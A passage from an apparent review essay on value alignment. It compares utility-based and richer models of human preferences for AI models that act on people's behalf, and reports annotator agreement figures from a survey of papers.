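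Some of the classifications were also hard to make. Pairs of annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a paper used utility maximisation and 75% of the time on whether it defined value. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.37 and 0.22, although such scores tend to be low when most answers are the same. The finding about definitions has independent support from *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), which reviewed 172 papers and found that their definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

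Readers of a paper about an assistant that will manage a person's affairs for years need to know whether the assistant is supposed to do what the person chooses, what she would choose on reflection, or what is right. Leaving this undefined matters less in a paper about making a chatbot's answers shorter.

### Utility-based and richer models compared

In this table, "utility-based" means a softmax planner with a single scale of value. "Richer" means a model that adds structured goals, reasons, gaps in preferences or limits on planning.

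| | Utility-based models | Richer models |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Good for simple goals and familiar options | Better when people plan badly or their goals have structure, otherwise often similar |
| Explanation | What the person wants and what it costs her | Can include why she wants it, if there is evidence beyond her choices |
| Generalisation | To new situations with the same outcomes or features | To new outcomes too, if the model has her reasons right |
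| Guidance for action | Always ranks the options, even when she doesn't | Can report that she has no ranking, but then needs another rule |

The evidence on prediction supports adding specific features to utility models more than it supports abandoning utility. SIPS and the model with And, Or and Then both matched people's judgements better than simpler models, but in both, plans still have costs and agents prefer lower-cost plans. Thresholds, by contrast, barely improved predictions of people's kidney decisions. Nobody has yet tested the critics' main proposal by comparing a model that evaluates, commensurates and decides with a weighted sum of the same features.

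In principle, the richer models have a clearer advantage in explanation and generalisation. But as with Miriam's and Tom's reasons for vaccination, this advantage comes from the detail, which a utility function can also include. Evidence of the reasons is also hard to get.

The two kinds of model fail in different ways when used for guidance. If noise in the data puts law at 50.1 and music at 50, an assistant that maximises utility will steer Nadia towards law with no sign that anything is wrong. An assistant that represents the gap in her preferences will recognise that it should leave the choice to her. But if both offers expire at midnight and she can't be reached, it will need a rule for choosing between them. Her preferences don't determine that rule, so its designers will have to decide what an assistant may do on someone's behalf.
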